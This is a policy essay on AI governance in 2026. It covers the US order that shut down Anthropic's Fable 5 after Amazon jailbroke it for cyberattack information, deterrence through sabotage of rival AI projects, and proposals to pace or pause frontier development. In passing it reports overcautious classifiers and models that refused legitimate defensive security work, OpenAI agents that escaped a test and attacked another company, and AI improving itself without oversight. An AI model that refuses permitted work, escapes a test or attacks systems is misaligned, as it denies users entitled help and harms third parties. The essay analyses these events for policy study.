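The nuclear comparison supports an objection to this view, because the American state controls nuclear secrets under a law that Congress passed, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Gruber reads Thompson's essay sympathetically, as a case against rule by corporations, but objects that it is Congress "that is absent." Neither the Pentagon in March nor the Commerce Department in June had a law written for frontier models, so officials adapted procurement and export laws.

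When people tell Thompson that Congress can't pass anything, he replies that they should admit they want unelected executives to decide. Ball's complaint is that when Congress fails to act, presidents improvise with whatever powers they already have, as happened in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5 on Thursday 11 June, two days after Anthropic released it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable to provide cyberattack information that it was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether the government had asked for the test.

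The two sides give different accounts of the next day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. Amodei had argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but they could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

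Anthropic received a letter at 5.21 that Friday afternoon from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. He gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The ban applied immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so the company shut down both models for everyone within hours.

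Amazon had found that Fable identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested these findings and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but the government has published no evidence against it. Officials could still reasonably have worried that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others.

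### Was it an export?

When Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, lawyers learned that Lutnick had relied on an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department sends these fairly regularly to stop sales of chips or chipmaking machines to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

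*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country and named no military-intelligence use. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It looks more promising for the government, but it leaves open whether anyone exported anything.

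A customer in London receives Fable's answers but never its weights. For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to show that technology was "released" to them, and the department's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could argue that a model's answers give the technology away, because a rival with enough of them can distill the model. But the bureau's rules on domestic releases weaken that argument, because they exempt object code, the form of a program that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

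In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He finds its legal framework plausible and thinks some outputs, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those outputs, but to block all of them the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which it considered necessary because the law had not traditionally covered such access.

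Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, Gizmodo reports. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. That November, the bureau wrote a general rule to control rented chips.

### How each model came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable remained unavailable.

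On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company offered government testers earlier access to powerful new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

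Accounts differ on how fully access to Mythos 5 was restored. Baran describes a complete withdrawal of the restrictions. But Anthropic wrote on the same day that it had restored Mythos only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government to restore it to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. On 1 July it added a notice that access to both models "is now restored", without specifying for whom. Most likely the legal ban ended for everyone on 30 June, while Anthropic kept consulting officials about which partners got Mythos. If so, the government still had a say over the model after withdrawing the order.

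### GPT-5.6

Before the Fable dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Customers first needed government clearance, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI described the process more mildly, writing that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

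The general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied having given OpenAI clearance, saying it didn't need any. No law required clearance, but the government had just shut down the best model of OpenAI's main competitor with a letter, so refusing to cooperate would have been risky.

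### Did the state behave as Thompson predicted?

Thompson was right that the government would want a say. OpenAI is better evidence of this than Anthropic. The Pentagon had turned to OpenAI after the break with Anthropic, but OpenAI still had to hold back its model, so spite towards one disobedient company can't be the explanation. An administration official also told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

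But neither of Thompson's two options came about. The government did not destroy Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), and Amodei kept his job. The company made concessions on how it releases models, and in the autumn it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Thompson could count the June promises as partial submission, but he presented the choice as binary, and Anthropic took a third option by submitting on releases while resisting on surveillance.

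Wiblin proposes a useful test of whether the government acted out of fear of a private superweapon. A government with that fear would deal with the whole industry, ask Congress for new powers, guard against leaks to China, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. In March the government did nearly the opposite, and Ball, who knew the administration from inside, says it believed AI progress had begun to level off the previous summer. By June it had moved somewhat closer to what Wiblin describes, with an executive order on voluntary testing before release and the request to OpenAI. Still, it let Fable return to the general public after 18 days and a software update, and nobody would return a nuclear weapon to its owner on those terms. Ball was also struck that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China had banned the British from using America's best models.

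Thompson writes about the state as if it were one actor. People with guns may have the last word, as Thompson says, but in 2026 the American government had not agreed on what to do. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Sacks defended that order, then warned at the end of June that restricting access to the best American models departed from Trump's own strategy. A federal judge also ruled against the Pentagon.

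### Did treating a model as a munition work?

In the view of the security researcher Peter Girnus, Anthropic had described its product as a munition in every press release. "Eventually a government takes you at your ..." he wrote. Lutnick treated access to a chatbot much as an arms official would treat a shipment of missiles, although he used rules for civilian technology with military uses. The United States controls actual munitions under a separate system.

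There is little evidence that the order denied China anything. Anthropic already barred Chinese users, and if its tests are right, a Chinese model could already do what Amazon had made Fable do. If a Chinese-linked group really had gained access, the shutdown would have locked it out for 18 days, along with all other users.

It worked much better as pressure on Anthropic. The company produced a new safeguard in under three weeks and promised the government a larger role in future releases. If Sacks is right that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw, the government probably had to use compulsion to get these results. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier mostly blocks routine defensive work, and programmers face more false alarms for very little extra safety.

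The restrictions mostly harmed people the government had no quarrel with, including Anthropic's American customers. Freifeld (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked for the restrictions to end. That number soon passed 120. Politicians abroad began calling for AI that the US government couldn't switch off.

Five senators listed some of the damage in a letter of 3 August, which Senator Schiff's office published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They wrote that shares in a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the shutdown. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence by itself. Their other example is stronger. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models, restricted as if knowledge of cyberattacks were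 a weapon, kept refusing to help.

Girnus also recalled that American attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s generally failed. The comparison only partly holds, because anyone with a copy of an encryption program could keep using it, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off from its own servers, and did so in an evening. Washington has control over closed American models that it never had over encryption and does not have over Kimi.

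Anthropic, the senators and Rozenshtein all want Congress to set the rules. Days before the order, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. The senators want to know how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and what notice and appeal a company will get. They would still let the government act quickly in an emergency. Under such a law, Lutnick could have suspended Fable that Friday afternoon, but he would have had to give Anthropic his reasons.

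## The view that rivals must be deterred or bargained with

A law that lets Washington suspend American models gives it no power over Chinese ones. Some people who think AI may become as dangerous as nuclear weapons doubt that the United States can keep a country as large and capable as China behind for long, or that trying would be safe. Some of them expect each country to hold the other back by threatening its most dangerous projects, while others want the two governments to agree on limits.

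### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal based on threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and when the paper came out Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

If one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to fail or succeed. Losing control of the system would endanger every other country. If the country keeps control, it may be able to track its rivals' nuclear submarines, shoot down their missiles or wreck their power grids.

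Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, it would produce a decade of progress in a year. They think a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control, and that some governments would do it anyway. Officials who feared losing to a rival might accept a chance of disaster of 10% or more. By contrast, before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

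A US congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily spot the site, that many of the scientists it needed would be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait passively for the result. Like them, Aschenbrenner expected each side to be tempted to attack the other's data centres. He saw this as a danger the United States had to survive in order to win, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think it will stop anyone from winning.

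Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). They say it already exists and that governments only have to recognise it. Under MAD, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, no power can gain by rushing for dominance, because its rival can disable its AI projects.

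They suggest a ladder of increasingly serious responses:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or disrupt data centres and their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on those data centres or power plants.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

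They expect that the physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer who blames bad luck for a spoiled run learns nothing about the threat, so undetected sabotage delays one project without deterring the next. Their proposal calls for each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so some threats have to be public.

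Several of their other ideas come from the Cold War. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a country that could shoot down missiles might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They also want companies to build the largest ones far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

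### Would the threat work?

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD deters a nuclear attack by threatening devastating retaliation, while MAIM would stop a project before it was finished, and a successful saboteur might escape retaliation. That is closer to a preventive attack on a country's nuclear programme. The paper's own examples of such attacks are not very encouraging. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Nobody carried out either attack, and both countries built large arsenals. Saboteurs did damage Iran's nuclear plant with the Stuxnet computer worm, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten them with.

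For MAIM to work, rivals must also notice a dangerous project in time. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training an AI's successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies, who they think can get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In one speculative version, an AI system would examine a site's code and report only whether the site is breaking the rules, so that inspectors never see secrets.

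Spying is probably the better answer for now, given how much the Soviets learned from Los Alamos. But the same paper urges governments to improve security at AI companies so that terrorists can't steal weights. A company can't easily build defences that keep out terrorists but let in Chinese intelligence, so as security improves, a rival state will see less and have to guess more.

Another difficulty is deciding what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare everyday AI services and disable only "destabilizing" projects, but companies use the same models for both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. This was not yet a recursion in Hendrycks's sense, because people were still involved. But the line lies somewhere between a model that writes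 much of a laboratory's code and one that runs the laboratory, and two hostile governments would have to agree on where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the powers spell out their thresholds in advance. That would help, although neither side will want to reveal how close its own projects are to them.

Even a well-aimed attack might fail. Let *s* be the chance that rivals stop a project, *V* what its builder gains if it succeeds, and *D* what the builder loses if it is stopped. The builder goes ahead if (1 − *s*)*V* > *sD*, or *s* < *V*/(*V* + *D*). If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage must work more than 10/11 of the time (about 91 per cent) to deter the builder. The more decisive AI is, the more reliable sabotage has to be as a deterrent.

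One reply is that saboteurs can try more than once. Four independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, would stop the project about 94 per cent of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a victim who discovers one will look for others. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a builder can't practically hide from attack. Putting a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

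The worst possibility is war. If secret sabotage fails and a government believes its rival is months from permanent dominance, it must either give up or escalate against a country with nuclear weapons. The precautions about cities and thresholds would make this less likely, but a government could still face that choice. The best defence in Superintelligence Strategy is that the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, because a frightened state will consider sabotage anyway. That seems right, and it is as much an argument against seeking an overwhelming lead as it is for MAIM. The paper doesn't expect the standoff to last for decades either, and treats it as a period in which both sides have reason to develop inspections.

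### Withholding AI from terrorists

Threats deter only those with something to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose a separate policy for "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. This three-part nonproliferation policy is meant to prevent them from getting dangerous AI capabilities at all.

Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep track of each one. A chip can estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it is in the wrong country. It could also require regular permission from its supplier to keep working. Companies would guard their weights, monitor their models and train them to refuse dangerous requests.

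Wide access to frontier AI would help attackers more than defenders, because an engineered virus spreads before anyone has a vaccine, and power stations and waterworks may run for years on software with known flaws. This argument for restricting access doesn't depend on who wins a race. The dangers threaten China as much as America, and the two countries could in principle enforce restrictions together, as the superpowers eventually did with the Nonproliferation Treaty.

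In practice the policy would affect China too. The paper's example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that gets chips under a valid licence and illegally sends them to China. A system that tracks every chip can enforce an American embargo as easily as a joint ban on supplying terrorists, and Chinese officials would want to know which purpose the system would serve before helping to build it.

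### Proposals to slow down together

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the same abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. Within 18 months, several of the leading AI companies were asking for something close to such a moratorium.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reports that the company thought a slowdown would probably be good, but asked for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause". The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) therefore overstates the request a little. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had published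 its *2028* paper, which says that democracies must lead. A global pause would have to include Chinese developers, and each side would need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop a way of doing this. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they requested an international effort on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Senior executives also signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories didn't ask China or anyone else to slow down yet, as Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which supports the request. The request is modest and makes sense even to someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary.

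Amodei went further in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

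Amodei wants to reach agreement with China in stages, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two countries would first ban AI help with biological weapons and require tests of powerful models before release. Later they might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. The last stage would be a full pause, but he thinks it unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. In the meantime, the United States would keep advanced chips from China and crack down on smuggling, rented foreign data centres, theft of models and unauthorised distillation.

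China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). President Trump instead objected that a slowdown could let China overtake America. Even so, Amodei later welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced when Xi Jinping visited that month.

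*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined an American law with risk assessments, outside tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The law would bind American developers. On China, Amodei repeated that the United States should seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

Embedded evaluators are his main way of checking compliance, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If American companies hesitate to open everything to American evaluators, they are unlikely to give Chinese evaluators desks and laptops, and Chinese companies have the same reason to refuse American evaluators.

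### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed instead that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise it as safeguards improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model is doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

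OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and said it lost ground to competitors as a result. Common standards would prevent a careful company from falling behind in this way. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

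To measure progress, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

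The measure is precise and takes few resources, but companies can train on the test text if it is public. Keeping the text secret requires someone whom every company trusts to hold it and run the test. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI calculated its published figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

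A limit on perplexity might also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could therefore build a dangerous model while staying within the limit.

Altman and Brockman call on other leading developers to join them but make no specific request of China. InfoCom points out that they also leave open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. If a Chinese company reported a perplexity score, nobody abroad would have to believe it.

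### What inspectors could see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is much stricter than any of the companies' proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, tracks AI chips to enforce the limit, and restricts dangerous research. The treaty would bind both countries, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

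Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, but research is harder to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Nobody can find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a larger, more visible cluster to learn which of its ideas worked at scale.

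Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and the most useful ones rely heavily on people. Only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI, so an agency could interview many of them and reward those who report a secret project. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Full-time inspectors could work inside AI companies, as they have in American nuclear power plants since 1978. These methods will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, because investigators can't expect an AI system to defect to another country as a human researcher might.

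A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

Nuclear agreements often covered what the parties could check. The New Indian Express notes that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Soviet-American talks that capped missiles. Satellites could count those missiles, but they can't measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor.

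This favours Amodei's narrower agreements. Foreign testers can ask any publicly available Chinese model for help with a biological weapon and see whether it refuses, without permission to enter a laboratory, but they couldn't test a secret military model that way. Better verification tools may let governments agree on more. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests, and calls for similar research for AI.

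### Does a lead help to get an agreement?

Amodei argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides room to negotiate limits. Fist, Khan and colleagues also think in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage and more time to manage the risks. But Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

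A simple model helps separate these claims. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 points in total to two rival countries, and an unrestrained race has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the countries are evenly matched and avoid disaster, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning all 100 points, so each expects 40 points from racing. An agreement that removed this risk would leave 100 points to divide, and both countries would gain from any split that gave each more than 40.

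Now suppose the United States is far ahead and would win nine times in ten. It expects 72 points from racing and China expects 8. Both still gain from a deal that gives the United States more than 72 and China more than 8. In each case the agreement saves 20 points by avoiding the disaster. A lead lets the United States claim more of the total, but it doesn't affect whether a deal is possible. Anthropic is therefore right that a leader can bargain and can expect better terms.

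The model assumes that both countries keep their word, but a lead makes that less likely. If America's advantage keeps growing, China has to worry that America will demand better terms later or leave the agreement. If China gets only a small share, it has more to gain by cheating. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In that model, cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't solve the problem, but the problem ends when the laggard comes to expect a catastrophe to do more harm. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more for an agreement than another chip control, yet Amodei's September essay covers the subject in one sentence.

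Cold War bargains did not require equal strength. When the superpowers signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. But each could already do appalling damage to the other, which had not been true when the Baruch Plan failed. The test ban probably depended on each side being able to punish the other for breaking it. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage, China already has some of that power, even with weaker models.

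A Chinese advance can also make America more willing to bargain. After DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American models, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was now the rational American response. A commanding lead can strengthen America's bargaining position, but a government that has one may decide it doesn't need an agreement.

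Anthropic can consistently want both a lead and an agreement if the agreement is narrow. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would make both the United States and China safer without changing which of them is ahead. A limit on the speed of AI development is much harder to combine with a commanding lead. If both countries improve at the same rate, a country 12 months behind stays 12 months behind, and it may fall further behind if the chip controls remain in place. Amodei says that pacing should not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", so he is asking China to accept staying behind. OpenAI's thresholds would work differently, because everyone else could catch up while the leader waited at one. China should therefore find them easier to accept, though they should be a harder sell to anyone who thinks the lead is vital.

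The United States could use chip controls to bargain for a broader deal, but only if it is willing to relax them. Goldstein and Salib want it to use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both sides, and a threat is useful in bargaining only if agreement ends it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts its access to computing power. Anthropic could answer by naming the limits and inspections that would be enough for it to support lifting some of the controls.

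The timing is also awkward. Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of agents within six to twelve months, but he expected the extra bargaining room to come from widening the lead over three to five years. He can reply that American companies should slow down now and that the narrow agreements can begin at once. But the speed limit, which addresses the danger he fears most, would still depend on leverage that might arrive years too late.

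## The view that AI is not like a bomb and should be widely available

Threats of sabotage and agreed speed limits both draw on Cold War ideas, and their supporters mostly assume that governments should stop the most capable AI from spreading. Critics of the nuclear comparison think it misleads governments about what AI is and how tightly anyone can control it. Some of these critics conclude that AI should be widely available, while others object only to the comparison and want stricter control of AI companies. Rejecting the comparison therefore doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model's weights.

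### AI and nuclear weapons compared

AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways, but only some of the differences weaken the case for withholding it.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on the case for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | War and deterrence | Most of the economy | Weakens it |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Copies of the weights cost almost nothing | Strengthens it before release, weakens it afterwards |
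| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Weakens it somewhat |
| Visibility to inspectors | Large plants, radioactive material | Large data centres, but weights are only files | Strengthens it for weights, but makes enforcement harder |
| Ownership | States | Mostly private companies | Leaves it alone |
| Possession or use | Possession alone brings power | Most harm comes from use, and better models add power gradually | Weakens it, unless superintelligence is decisive |
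| Value to defenders | Deters attacks | Finds and repairs software flaws, but helps less against a new virus | Weakens it for hacking, not for biology |

Horowitz and Kahn point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, that civilian nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial and many military uses not to involve weapons. A country can run its hospitals as well as any other without the bomb, but without good AI it may fall behind in medicine, software and office work. Withholding AI therefore harms people much more than withholding the bomb does. This is a good argument against barring whole countries from AI, but a weak one against a filter that blocks only requests for cyberweapons.

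Such a filter is hard to build. As Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI has nothing like the gap between power-station and bomb-grade uranium. A model that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, so a company has to judge requests by their wording and sender, and it will sometimes judge wrongly.

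AI looks more dangerous than the bomb in one respect, because it can be easily copied. A country that gives away a bomb has one fewer, but a company whose weights leak still has its model, and so does everyone with a copy. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology because some failures may be irreversible, but warns that AI spreads so much more easily that treaties may be too slow to govern it. Easy copying is a reason for caution before a release, but it also means that withholding one model achieves little once somebody has published another as good. Running the copies still takes chips, so a terrorist group with stolen weights and a few computers could not run a million AI hackers.

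Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. People smuggle chips, Chinese factories may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero also reject the nuclear model, but they think governments can use chips to limit who trains the most advanced models.

The contrast with uranium is smaller than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, since the main barrier to a uranium bomb was building an enrichment plant rather than obtaining ore, and other countries eventually learned to build one. They may learn to make advanced chips too, although TSMC now makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch company. Horowitz and Kahn's point about algorithms is stronger. Physics sets a rough minimum on the uranium in a bomb, but nobody has found a minimum on the computing power a given ability requires.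 Chip controls may therefore become less effective over time, though Horowitz and Kahn accept that the controls can still delay competitors.

Reactors, centrifuges and fuel are much easier for inspectors to notice crossing a border than a file is, and nuclear suppliers have relied on this. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which buyers get fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. A supplier of AI weights could ask for a similar promise but would struggle to check whether the buyer kept it, which is a reason not to give weights to a hostile state.

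States built nuclear weapons and still control them. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built only two. A dangerous model is just as dangerous in a rival's hands whoever built it, so private ownership does not weaken the basic case for withholding. It does make withholding harder, because companies earn money by distributing their products widely.

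Horowitz and Kahn call the value of a nuclear weapon binary, because even one old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. An AI model's value, they argue, depends on how well it performs. If they are right, a rival a few months behind already has most of what matters, and denying it the newest model achieves less than denying a country its first bomb. But the same reasoning gives withholding some lasting value, because a somewhat better model is worth having however good the rival's is, whereas the American nuclear monopoly ended for good in 1949. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect something like that, so they can accept the point about today's models and still want a lead.

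A bomb gives its owner power even while it sits in a silo. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, that the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse models that companies have released. This is a reason to control what people do with AI more than who has it. But a model can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped a test and attacked the company Hugging Face.

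### What the critics want instead

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. They would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards for technology already in wide use, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. That approach suits AI in banks and hospitals very well, but it does little to stop a state that wants to use AI for an attack, just as civil aviation standards don't stop air forces from dropping bombs.

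Klyman and Piliero would restrict what countries do with AI. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither could stop the other from learning to hack. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar promise about AI in influence operations, and suggest that countries notify each other of dangerous incidents or large training runs. They also want companies to assess risky models in secure facilities before release. They think stopping a finished model from spreading is nearly impossible. That is true of published weights, but a company can keep a model on its own servers as long as its security holds.

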